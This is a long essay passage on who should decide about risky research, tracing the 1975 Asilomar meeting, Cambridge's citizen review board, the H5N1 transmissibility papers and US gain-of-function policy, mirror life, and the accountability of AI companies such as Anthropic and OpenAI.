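About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg had chosen the guests himself. David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told them that the organisers had invited them for their expertise or their involvement in the research. Nobody represented laboratory technicians, environmental groups or people who lived near a laboratory. A few lawyers came to talk about public policy, and sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

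The list was narrow even judged on expertise alone. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics, asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had experience of handling organisms that could cause one. They admitted, rather sheepishly, that they had probably all had too little. Many people at the meeting knew how to splice genes, but few knew how to contain germs. Sheldon Krimsky, a Tufts University sociologist who later wrote a history of the dispute, thought the organisers could have asked for nominations from health organisations that worked on infectious disease.

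On the third day somebody handed out an open letter from Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists. It argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate this work wisely on their own, and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The signatories were themselves biologists, mostly at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Berg had invited one of them, Jonathan Beckwith, who didn't attend. The meeting never formally discussed the letter.

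The organisers also limited the meeting to laboratory safety, setting aside biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings. The guests discussed how the research should proceed, but not whether it should. This can be defended as modesty, since biologists know something about how germs escape and have no special insight into whether parents should choose their children's genes. But restarting the work would bring decisions about the excluded subjects closer, and the guests didn't say who should make them.

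The scientists did produce a sensible way of thinking about safety. They would estimate an experiment's risk and match the precautions to the estimate, rather than simply calling the experiment safe or dangerous. Some precautions were physical, such as sealed rooms and filtered air. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, also promoted biological precautions, which meant using bacteria and viruses so weakened that they would die if they got out.

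The estimates were largely guesses. One panel put experiments with random pieces of mammal DNA in the highest class because mammals seemed most likely to carry something that could infect people. Nobody could check this without doing the experiments the panel thought were too risky. Fredrickson says the panel assigned its containment levels arbitrarily, and it probably had no alternative.

Baltimore had warned the participants that if they couldn't agree, there was nobody else to turn to. On the last evening the lawyers disagreed, explaining that the public was paying for the research and would insist on a say in it, and that anyone harmed by it might sue. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to stand together and show that they could finish what they had started.

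The organisers stayed up that night writing a statement, and the guests had from 8.30 until lunchtime to discuss it. They voted overwhelmingly to end the pause and let work go ahead with appropriate safeguards. Berg then called for a vote on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he couldn't support something without seeing the wording. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, a co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 letter but now wanted fewer restrictions. Anderson voted in favour, but only because he hadn't had time to think through the issues. The process was reasonable for a provisional agreement among colleagues but would be a poor one for making law.

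### From an agreement to federal guidelines

The NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met the next day and adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The committee, made up mainly of biomedical researchers, took more than a year to write the full guidelines. In February 1976 the NIH's director held a public hearing with advisers from law and ethics as well as science, and the committee made some changes in response. The NIH issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976.

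The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 was an ordinary laboratory where staff followed good practice, and P4 was a sealed facility like those used for the deadliest germs. P3, between them, had restricted entry and inward airflow to stop anything drifting out. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment for *E. coli* (EK1 to EK3). EK1 was the standard laboratory strain. For EK2, tests had to show that no more than about one cell in 100 million could maintain the inserted DNA outside the laboratory.

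The NIH had a good claim to impose these rules on anyone who took its money, because it was a public agency and a funder may set conditions on its grants. But the rules didn't bind companies that paid for their own research. The NIH also had a milder version of the Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest, because it promoted the research it was now regulating.

### Making policy in private

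Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings on the subject two months after Asilomar, according to Time's *Doomsday*. He thought it commendable that the scientists had considered the social consequences of their work, but not enough. Scientists alone had decided to begin the pause and to end it, and in Kennedy's view they had made public policy in private. A statement in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) hearings argued that the people at risk must help make the choice.

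The scientists could reply that they had acted before anyone was hurt, published their worries and let reporters watch them argue. They had also stopped their own experiments, even though a few months' delay could let a rival make a discovery first. Most of this is true and to their credit, since few industries have ever stopped work over a danger that nobody had yet shown to exist.

The claim to openness is weaker than the rest, because the reporters couldn't tell anyone what the scientists were deciding until they had decided it. The scientists' long-term interests also differed from their short-term ones. *Trust in Science* quotes Berg's later recollection that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". The lawyers at Asilomar had encouraged this fear by warning that others would step in if the scientists didn't take the lead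 (Connecticut Public, 2025). People can make good rules to avoid worse ones, but this motive gave the scientists a reason to keep the decision to themselves.

Kennedy's complaint is stronger against the scientists' decision to resume the research than against their decision to pause it. They needed nobody's permission to pause, because pausing exposed nobody to a new germ, but resuming might expose people who had never heard of Asilomar.

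By July 1976 Kennedy was congratulating the NIH on involving outsiders, and he wanted the government to extend its guidelines to private companies. He later sponsored a bill for a federal commission like the one that regulated nuclear power. According to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech's 1st "Asilomar Moment"* (2015), the bill died in a House committee, partly because the chairmen of the committee and of the subcommittee working on it disliked each other. The NIH therefore kept control, but without strong support from Congress.

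### Harvard's laboratory and the mayor

On 19 February 1976, a classified notice in the *Cambridge Chronicle* announced a public meeting about Harvard's plan to "renovate" some laboratory space. The notice didn't mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory (Scheffler 2025, *Asilomar Goes Underground*). The NIH, which wrote the safety rules, was also providing $500,000 for the project (Leber 2025, *Eine Kontroverse auf Tape*).

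Several Harvard biologists objected, including Ruth Hubbard and her husband, the Nobel laureate George Wald. Worried scientists invited a city councillor to watch the university debate the plan, and in June a local weekly put the story on its cover, where one of Mayor Alfred Vellucci's secretaries noticed it. Vellucci knew no molecular biology, but he had often quarrelled with Harvard and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard to make a car park.

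The council held hearings on 23 June and 7 July before overflowing crowds. One protester's sign read "No recombination without representation!", according to Rice University's *From recombinant DNA to AI*. When a Harvard biochemist told Vellucci that the work was safe, he replied that as a boy he had woken one morning to find millions of dead fish in the Charles River. His story helps to explain why a university's promises about what went down its drains didn't reassure residents, though it wasn't evidence about the risks from bacteria.

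Vellucci asked the dean of Harvard's School of Public Health, who came from Brookline, how he would feel if the accident happened there. The dean conceded that he would sympathise with the mayor. His expertise in public health didn't help him much, because the question was about who should have to live next to the risk.

At the second hearing the council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on experiments that needed P3 or P4 containment, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The councillors had a straightforward claim to authority, because Cambridge's voters had elected them and Massachusetts law had long let towns prevent activities that might injure public health. But their authority didn't extend to everyone at risk. The chairman of Harvard's biohazards committee had asked why people talked only about Cambridge, when an escaped organism might travel anywhere.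 He meant to calm people, but his point was a reason to involve Boston as well.

### A hundred hours of biology

The City of Cambridge (1976) left the choice of a review board to its manager, James Sullivan, who explained his decision in a letter to the council on 6 August. He had considered a board of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, but thought the two sides would fight over the neutral members. He had also considered a board of scientists, but scientists' disagreement about the danger had created the city's problem, and he thought it would be hard to find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. He also worried about letting people with an interest in the experiments control them.

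Sullivan therefore chose residents. They included a former mayor who was now a businessman, a structural engineer, a public health nurse, and a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital. Krimsky also served on the board. None of them had done biological research, according to Cambridge Day, a local news site. But one was a doctor who specialised in infectious disease, and Anderson had found that kind of knowledge lacking at Asilomar.

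The board could hire consultants, see the laboratory plans and ask for reports from the biohazard committees at Harvard and MIT. It met twice a week for four months and, rather like a jury, heard from both sides. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*, the members listened to 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and then deliberated for 25 hours. They did not become experts in molecular biology, but they had far longer to think about their rules than the guests at Asilomar had on the final morning.

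The board recommended unanimously that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines, with some additions. In its report of January 1977 it wrote that the "inner circles of the scientific establishment" shouldn't settle the balance of risks and benefits. It also saw an advantage in having no scientists in charge, because its members hadn't felt the sympathy that might have led a panel of researchers to worry about colleagues losing grants or leaving town.

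The board declined to discuss the "philosophical issues" of genetic engineering, which it considered outside its task. The organisers of Asilomar had left out much the same questions. Bringing in residents changed who judged the safety of the research but didn't lead to a wider debate about what the research was for.

The Harvard Crimson reported that both Wald, who opposed the research, and the Harvard biochemist Matthew Meselson, who supported it, praised the board's work. Their praise suggests that people accept losing an argument more easily if a fair panel has heard their case, though it doesn't prove that the board was right.

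### Nearly the same rules

The council passed the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) on 7 February by nine votes to none. Even Vellucci voted for it. The ordinance made the NIH guidelines binding on all recombinant DNA work in the city, and then went further:

- All P3 experiments had to use bacteria weakened to at least the EK2 standard.
- The city banned any experiment that the NIH thought needed more than P3 and EK2 together.
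- Laboratories had to train all their staff, test the new organisms for resistance to common antibiotics, and try to find out whether the organisms were surviving in their workers' guts.
- Each institution's biohazards committee needed a representative of the technicians and a member of the community with no ties to the institution.
- A new city committee would review proposals and inspect laboratories. Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the city could close the laboratory.

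Most of the scientific content of Cambridge's rules came from the NIH. A molecular biologist could fairly complain that residents had spent months studying the NIH rules only to adopt nearly all of them. That they did so is good evidence that the scientists had done their work competently, but competence alone gave them no authority over Cambridge. Similarly, a surgeon who operates without asking has treated the patient improperly, even if the patient would have agreed after a month of studying the operation.

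The process mattered because the residents could have said no. The board could have recommended a ban, and the council, which had already stopped the riskier work, might well have passed one. The board resembled the citizen panels that Dahl later proposed for nuclear policy, with the advantage that the city council could turn its advice into law.

If the NIH later lowered the containment required for an experiment, Cambridge's committee had to approve the change before it applied in the city. The ordinance also covered private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not. This soon became important because, according to Scheffler, commercial uses came to account for at least 95% of work with recombinant DNA.

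In 1982 a technician at Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The company said the bacteria weren't dangerous, but its president ended up collecting samples from the sewers and answering questions from city officials. Scheffler argues that companies still came to prefer places with local rules, because they could invest there without fearing that an alarmed public would suddenly shut them down. By 2024 ninety communities in Greater Boston had such rules, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology firms in the world. Harvard and MIT would surely have attracted many of those firms anyway, but the ordinance didn't drive the industry away.

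Leber thinks historians and journalists have turned Cambridge into a myth. He finds the events less revolutionary than their reputation as a model of public participation suggests, and thinks an archive of interviews at MIT helped to exaggerate their importance. He is probably right that the drama of the hearings has made the outcome look more radical than it was. The city checked the experts' work and kept some power to check it again, but it didn't overthrow them.

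### Asilomar as a model

Asilomar became a more famous model than Cambridge. In 2017, AI researchers met there to agree on principles for their own field. *Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) argues that the meeting's approach, in which scientists keep the public's trust by regulating themselves, is a more important legacy than its particular rules. Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, have criticised this approach for letting scientists decide which questions count. The scientists at Asilomar concentrated on keeping engineered organisms inside laboratories, but the public later fought bitterly over engineered crops that companies planted outdoors.

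Fredrickson defends the meeting by arguing that critics and admirers alike should judge it by what people knew in 1975, not by hindsight, even though none of the feared disasters had happened by the time he wrote. He also has a point about the guest list, since Krimsky himself admitted that a more open meeting might have lost control of the issues. The biologists disagreed about plasmids, and they might not have reached agreement in three and a half days if they had also had to discuss weapons and the human future.

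But this defends Asilomar as a first step, while Hurlbut and Jasanoff object to using it as a complete way of governing. The scientists were well placed to call a halt and draft technical rules, but much less well placed to decide alone that the halt should end. The NIH seems to have accepted part of this criticism, because it later required the local committees overseeing the research to include members from outside the institution.

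In February 2025 Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University, and Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, held an anniversary meeting at Asilomar. It brought together 300 people from six continents for four days, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. That was about twice as many as in 1975, when nobody came from Africa or South America. The wider guest list made it more likely that someone would raise a problem that molecular biologists had missed. But the guests didn't answer to voters and couldn't make their conclusions binding, whereas the Cambridge council had a mandate and could close a laboratory. Campos has since written about the Cambridge hearings as an early case of citizens demanding a say in a new technology.

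## Research on dangerous pathogens since the 2011 bird flu experiments

The biologists at Asilomar set aside biological weapons and focused on accidents. In 2011, two flu laboratories finished experiments that raised both concerns. The argument over who should decide about these experiments began after the laboratories had sent their papers to journals.

By early 2012 health officials knew of nearly 600 people who had caught H5N1 bird flu since 2003. More than half had died, but the virus rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin each made versions of the virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*.

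### Who could stop two papers

The US government created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) in 2004 to advise it on research that others might misuse. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main results but leave out details that would let someone copy the work. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), health officials needed to know that H5N1 could adapt to spread between mammals, which nobody had been sure of before, but the methods might help somebody start a pandemic.

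The government had asked the board what to do about two finished papers, so the board considered what a terrorist could learn from them. It was too late to advise on whether anyone should make the viruses. The board also had no power over the Dutch university or either journal. According to a press statement by NSABB (2012), its advice went to the director of the NIH and the American health secretary, who would then consult the rest of the government.

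The NIH was badly placed to receive this advice because it had funded the experiments and its staff organised the board's meetings. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) called the board "independent" and, in the same sentence, described the experiments as "NIH-funded research".

The journals had the most direct control over publication, since an editor can reject a paper without anyone's permission. Both journals were willing to leave out the details if the US government found a way to send them to scientists with a good reason to see them. But editors like to publish important papers in full. When the biosecurity board later changed its mind and recommended publication, *Nature*'s editor-in-chief said his staff were "delighted", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

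In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would pause experiments of this kind for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. As at Asilomar, the researchers themselves decided when to stop and when to start again, though they told colleagues in countries that hadn't yet settled their rules, including the United States, to keep waiting.

The World Health Organization (WHO) invited 22 people to Geneva that February. Most were flu specialists, and the group included Fouchier, Kawaoka, journal editors, funders and people from countries that had supplied the viruses. They preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. This was roughly what one would expect, because flu research depends on laboratories around the world sharing samples and results. The American board's job was to consider misuse. The two groups had different dangers in mind, so they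 could disagree even if both were sincere and well informed.

European export rules require a licence to send abroad certain goods and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon, and the Dutch government held that they covered sending Fouchier's manuscript to an American journal. Fouchier thought basic research was exempt, but he applied under protest and got his licence in April. A Dutch court sided with the government in 2013. An appeals court set that ruling aside two years later without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

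Of these bodies, the Dutch government had the clearest authority over Fouchier, because he worked in the Netherlands and Dutch voters could replace the government. But the law let it decide only whether the information could leave the European Union, and an export office has no special expertise in flu.

### The reversal of March 2012

The American board met again in closed session on 29 and 30 March. Fouchier and Kawaoka had revised their papers, and the board heard a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific clarifications.

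The majority thought the revised papers wouldn't help anyone cause harm in the near future, because the viruses in them didn't seem both deadly and able to spread through the air. They also thought the findings might help officials spot dangerous strains in birds and people. They worried that other countries would cooperate less if the United States seemed to be holding back useful health information.

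The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could directly help someone misuse the research. They also doubted that the findings would do much good soon, since existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu before it spread. Both sides had read the same papers and heard the same briefing, but they disagreed partly about the virus and partly about how much risk was worth taking for a benefit that might come years later. Flu experts have no special authority to settle the second question.

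The reversal also had a more practical reason. In December the board had assumed that somebody could give the missing details to some scientists and hide them from everyone else. By March nobody had built a system to do this, and the board noted that many of the obstacles were legal. The only realistic choices were therefore to publish everything or to suppress the details altogether, and some members who had wanted a redacted paper presumably preferred to publish everything.

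Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist on the board, complained afterwards that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce this result. Outsiders had little chance to check whether he was right. By contrast, the Royal Society in London planned to webcast its own two-day discussion the following week, according to CIDRAP's *Major players weigh implications of NSABB H5N1 reversal*. The American board had good reason to keep the briefing secret, but not necessarily the rest of the meeting.

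The WHO's response also showed that it had little formal power. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reports that Keiji Fukuda, a senior WHO official, declined to comment on the reversal because the board had addressed its advice to American officials, who hadn't yet said what they would do. The officials accepted the advice in April, and both papers had appeared by the end of June.

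### The countries where the viruses came from

Fouchier's team worked from an H5N1 virus found in Indonesia, and Kawaoka's used part of one found in Vietnam. By 2012 H5N1 had killed more than 150 people in Indonesia, more than in any other country.

Around the end of 2006, Indonesia stopped sending H5N1 samples to the WHO's laboratories after its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian sample. Indonesia had provided its samples for free and would probably have struggled to afford the vaccine. Supari argued that a country owns the viruses found on its territory.

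Ownership seems a weak basis for her complaint. Birds carry flu across borders, and if a country holds back samples, everyone, including its own citizens, may end up with a vaccine against the wrong strain. But Indonesia also had a claim as an affected party. Its people were dying of the disease, and in a pandemic they would have been among the last to get a vaccine. Indonesia could reasonably want something in return for helping to make one.

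In May 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a framework for pandemic flu that gave Indonesia part of what it wanted. Countries share their samples, and companies that use the WHO's network of laboratories pay towards its costs and promise a share of their vaccines or other products. Laboratories that receive samples should also try to involve scientists from the country of origin. In 2025 the members adopted a Pandemic Agreement that would extend this arrangement to other pathogens, but they still had to negotiate an annex containing the detailed rules.

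The framework gives the supplying countries a share of the benefits of research but no vote on which experiments are too dangerous. The American board heard from foreign experts and thought the papers would help places where H5N1 was common, but the American government had appointed every voting member. A virus that escaped in Rotterdam or Wisconsin could have reached Jakarta, which had far fewer hospital beds per person.

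Letting every country that might suffer veto such research would stop almost all of it. It would be much easier to give a country a seat on the committee that reviews experiments with its samples. This wouldn't represent everyone at risk, but somebody from an affected country could ask questions before the experiment took place.

### Pausing the money

The NSABB thought that governments should spot such problems early in the research, before anyone writes a paper. The easiest way to do this was to control funding. In the summer of 2014, American government laboratories mishandled anthrax and H5N1, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. That October, the White House paused new federal funding for research expected to make flu and two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, more harmful or more transmissible. People call such work "gain-of-function"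 research, although the term also covers many harmless experiments.

During the pause experts disagreed enormously about the risk. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby estimated that a laboratory working on a deadly, transmissible flu had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance each year of starting a pandemic. They multiplied this by the number of people a pandemic might kill:

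- Low estimate: 0.01% × 20 million = 2,000 expected deaths a year.
- High estimate: 0.1% × 1.4 billion = 1.4 million expected deaths a year.

Fouchier replied that, with the precautions in his own laboratory, an accidental infection that spread to others should happen less than once in 33 billion years. That is longer than the age of the universe, and the estimate makes little allowance for mistakes nobody has thought of. But Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate also had a weakness, because it relied on accident records from laboratories that may have been less careful than Fouchier's. A committee that chose between these estimates would in effect have decided whether the research went ahead, so its membership mattered a great deal.

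### Reviewers without names

The pause ended in December 2017, when a new review process replaced it. The NIH first judged whether a proposal might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen. If it thought so, it sent the proposal to a committee in its parent department, Health and Human Services. After the committee gave its advice, the NIH decided whether to fund the research.

The department didn't publish the reviewers' names or their reports. In 2019 journalists at *Science* revealed that the committee had approved new flu experiments involving Kawaoka and Fouchier. Lipsitch and Inglesby complained that the public couldn't find out who had judged the risks acceptable, or why. Officials replied that confidentiality protected the scientists' proposals and let reviewers speak frankly.

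This is a fair defence of ordinary grant reviews, where anonymous scientists decide whether a project is any good, but it is much less convincing when the reviewers are deciding what risk to impose on strangers. People couldn't tell whether a reviewer had worked with an applicant, or whether anybody on the committee knew how to contain a virus. The reviewers resembled Lazar's secret litter constables, except that the reviewers' department had a list of them.

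The NIH also controlled which proposals reached the committee, and by 2021 it had sent only three. It had decided that coronavirus experiments it funded in Wuhan through an American non-profit didn't need the extra review. Nobody has shown that those experiments caused the COVID-19 pandemic. But when people questioned that decision, the agency had to defend both its judgement and its own grant.

In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that covered more pathogens and required scientists and their universities to look for dangerous projects before the funding agency did. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On 5 May President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. In the meantime he moved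 to cut off funding for the most dangerous experiments. Axios' *Trump order cuts funds for "gain-of-function" research* (2025) reports that he implied such work could have caused the pandemic.

The officials missed their September deadline. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts of the new policy for the NIH, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. Universities had prepared for an earlier set of rules that was dropped the day before it was due to take effect, and they then waited more than fourteen months for the next set.

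### A ban that still needs a judge

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The ban covers work such as making a pathogen more harmful, helping it spread or bringing back an extinct one, if that work could seriously damage society. NIH's director called this the first explicit prohibition of its kind, in NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Wain-Hobson, who has long written against risky virology, reads the policy as barring experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's.

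The ban leaves room for judgement. According to a footnote, where research contributes to medical products such as vaccines, people should weigh this benefit against the possible harm. Cobb (2026) notes in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* that earlier policies relied on a limited list of pathogens, while this one considers the likely consequences of an experiment. Anyone can read a list, though it can miss a new danger. The new policy depends more on judgement, and the scientist seeking funding makes the first assessment.

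If a scientist thinks a project might qualify as dangerous, a panel at the university helps assess it. The panel must have at least five members, none with a conflict of interest. A single national body then reviews the project before any agency may fund it. This body must publish its members' names, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, and report each year on its recommendations. It may also check up to a quarter of the projects that scientists have declared harmless. These rules improve on those of 2017.

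The policy overstates this body's independence by calling it an "independent third-party" reviewer. The funding agencies set it up, government officials sit on it alongside outside experts, and it can only make recommendations. An expert quoted by Infection Control Today (2026) asked "who chooses who sits at the table", a choice the policy gives to the funders.

The agencies had until 17 November to explain how they would apply the policy. A week later Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes, still showed no such guidance from the NIH. Research that the NIH had flagged earlier remained paused.

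### Should the funder decide?

A funder has some advantages as a judge of dangerous research. It understands the research, and it can stop a project by declining to pay for it, without waiting for Congress to pass a law. The NIH can also turn down a flu experiment and spend the money on cancer research, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote one technology.

The NIH's staff and advisers come from the same professional world as the applicants. Once the agency has paid for a project, it can't admit that the project was too dangerous without admitting its own mistake. The molecular biologist Alina Chan wrote in the *New York Times* in August 2026 that binding rules should come from "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies paying for it" (quoted in The Defender, *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*).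 That month the NIH, which its *Request for Comment* (2026) calls "the world's largest public funder of biomedical research", proposed new biosafety rules for the laboratories it funds.

Chan seems right that an independent regulator should make the final decision. The NIH could still advise on the science and refuse any project, but it shouldn't be able to approve a dangerous one against the regulator's advice. A bill that Senator Rand Paul introduced in 2024 would have given a new board this kind of power over federally funded work.

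Independent reviewers should protect research as well as restrict it. A government that has publicly blamed a laboratory for COVID-19 has a political reason to ban too much. The American Society for Microbiology warns that the new restrictions could weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research*. The society represents people whose grants are at stake, but it could still be right. A reviewer chosen by neither the White House nor the applicants would be better placed to judge.

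The government also can't control research through funding when the money comes from elsewhere. Universities that take federal money must tell the government about dangerous work they do with private money, but the policy can only encourage other laboratories to follow equivalent procedures. According to the policy, stopping all such research will take further legislation. A legislature can regulate laboratories whether or not they take grants, and Florida's has already banned such research within the state, whoever pays for it.

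### Mirror life

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. Life uses almost entirely one form of each, with left-handed building blocks for proteins and right-handed sugars. Mirror life would use the opposite forms. No such organism exists, but Glickstein (2026) says in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that scientists might be able to develop one in the next 10 to 30 years.

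Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice a mirror bacterium. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not be able to attack it either. In December 2024, 38 scientists wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. They published a 299-page technical report alongside the article.

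According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of these scientists had themselves hoped to make mirror organisms until their own analysis dissuaded them. Their willingness to argue against their own ambitions counts in their favour. They would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs and which some of them work on. That is probably the right limit, since a molecule can't reproduce, but someone without a stake in the drugs should check it.

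The danger remains uncertain. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, British government science advisers have pointed out that a mirror structure might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells. The 38 scientists left room for new evidence on such questions, but they had no power to appoint anyone to judge it.

Several organisations have since supported the call. KZ24 reports that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 that creating mirror life could be catastrophic, and that the American research organisation RAND proposed a strategy in July to stop anyone from doing so. Specialists also met in Singapore in September to discuss mirror life, but neither they nor these organisations can forbid an experiment.

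The US government partly acted on the call in a footnote to its July policy, which counts creating mirror organisms as dangerous gain-of-function research. Nobody may therefore use US federal research money to make one, in the United States or abroad. A company could still try with its own money, as could a laboratory funded by another government. The footnote also doesn't cover purely computational work, so a scientist could generally use federal funding to design a mirror organism on a computer.

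The Straits Times article calls for global rules and for checks on orders of synthetic DNA and RNA, which would also cover privately funded laboratories. Governments would have to agree on who runs the checks and who decides when the evidence of safety is good enough. They may find this easier now than later, because no country has mirror life and a ban could treat them all alike. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had to make an exception for countries that already had nuclear weapons.

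## AI companies as governors of their own models

The US government can discourage a dangerous virus experiment by refusing to fund it. It lacks this leverage over frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, because investors and customers fund their work. As of late 2025, Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. According to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, this left the companies largely to police themselves.

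Seven former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Both companies say that AI could do catastrophic harm, and both have set up unusual arrangements to restrain themselves while they build it.

### The case for building it yourself

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, sets out the companies' case most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). It goes roughly like this:

1. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, and some will do so whatever we do.
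2. How dangerous it is depends heavily on how carefully they build it.
3. A careful company at the front can make its own models safer and push its rivals to be more careful too.
4. So careful companies should be at the front.

Amodei calls the process in the third step a "race to the top" and describes how it works in hiring. When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few of these messages, he says, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He thinks this makes AI less dangerous than it would be if Anthropic didn't exist.

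Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Suppose the chance of disaster would be 10% without the careful company, and its example lowers this by 2 percentage points. If its presence also makes everyone hurry, and that adds 3 points, the chance rises to 11% and the world would have been better off without the company. Nobody knows the real numbers, and Amodei dislikes treating the risk as a fixed roll of the dice, but his argument needs the example to lower the risk by more than the hurry raises it. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that it does. He thinks Anthropic's best practices are still woefully inadequate, and points out that by Amodei's own account a company can set a good example from second place.

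The first step is also weaker than it looks. Each company can truthfully say that the others would carry on without it, but the companies together can't use this to show that the race is inevitable, because they are the ones racing. Sharma and Monalisa, two researchers writing in The Indian Express, observe that each company can consider itself responsible even though the race as a whole remains irresponsible.

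Even if the argument shows that Anthropic does nothing wrong by building AI, and perhaps that a conscientious engineer should work there, it doesn't show that Anthropic may decide how much danger everyone else has to live with. If a reckless firm were about to build the plant in region A that might kill 5,000 people in region B, a careful firm would have a good reason to take the contract instead. The people of B should be glad that it did, but they would still want a say in how safe the plant must be and whether it opens.

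Erman and Furendal explain in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies* that AI companies have a kind of authority because of their knowledge and market power, but nobody has authorised them to make policy on other people's behalf. People can give such authority directly, by electing someone, or indirectly, through a body they have elected. For example, states gave the Red Cross a mandate under the Geneva Conventions to monitor how armies follow the laws of war. Erman and Furendal doubt that companies will get such mandates, since governments usually give them to organisations with a moral purpose. They allow that a company might still strengthen democratic values by being open and accountable, if it isn't just trying to win over customers.

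Amodei's best answer is that there isn't time. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Amodei therefore wants companies to agree on standards while legislatures work on laws. This is a fairly good argument from emergency, but it supports temporary standards that a legislature can replace.

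### Who can overrule OpenAI's management

If companies are going to hold this power for now, it matters whether anyone can stop them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision, and prevent or interrupt the action while that still makes a difference. The definition also requires that someone answer for failing to do so. The paper adds that a power to stop something is only a claim until somebody has used or tested it.

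OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit, and the non-profit's board kept control after a commercial subsidiary took on most of the work. The directors' duty was to the mission of making powerful AI benefit all of humanity, and investors had no vote. The board tested its power on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

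The directors may have been wrong to dismiss the chief executive. They explained themselves so poorly that outsiders could hardly tell, and a board that claims to act for humanity should have been able to give the public a reason. But the pressure that reversed the decision came from employees, many of whom hoped to sell shares soon, and from an investor that had put in billions, while the rest of humanity had no part in it. The episode also showed that a board can have the legal right to dismiss a chief executive and still be unable to do it if the staff can leave and take the company's value with them.

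In December 2024 OpenAI proposed changing the structure so that the non-profit would give up control of the subsidiary. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who make sure that charities in their states keep to their purposes, could have challenged the plan in court. After talks with both, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in charge. The revised plan, completed in October 2025, turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares.

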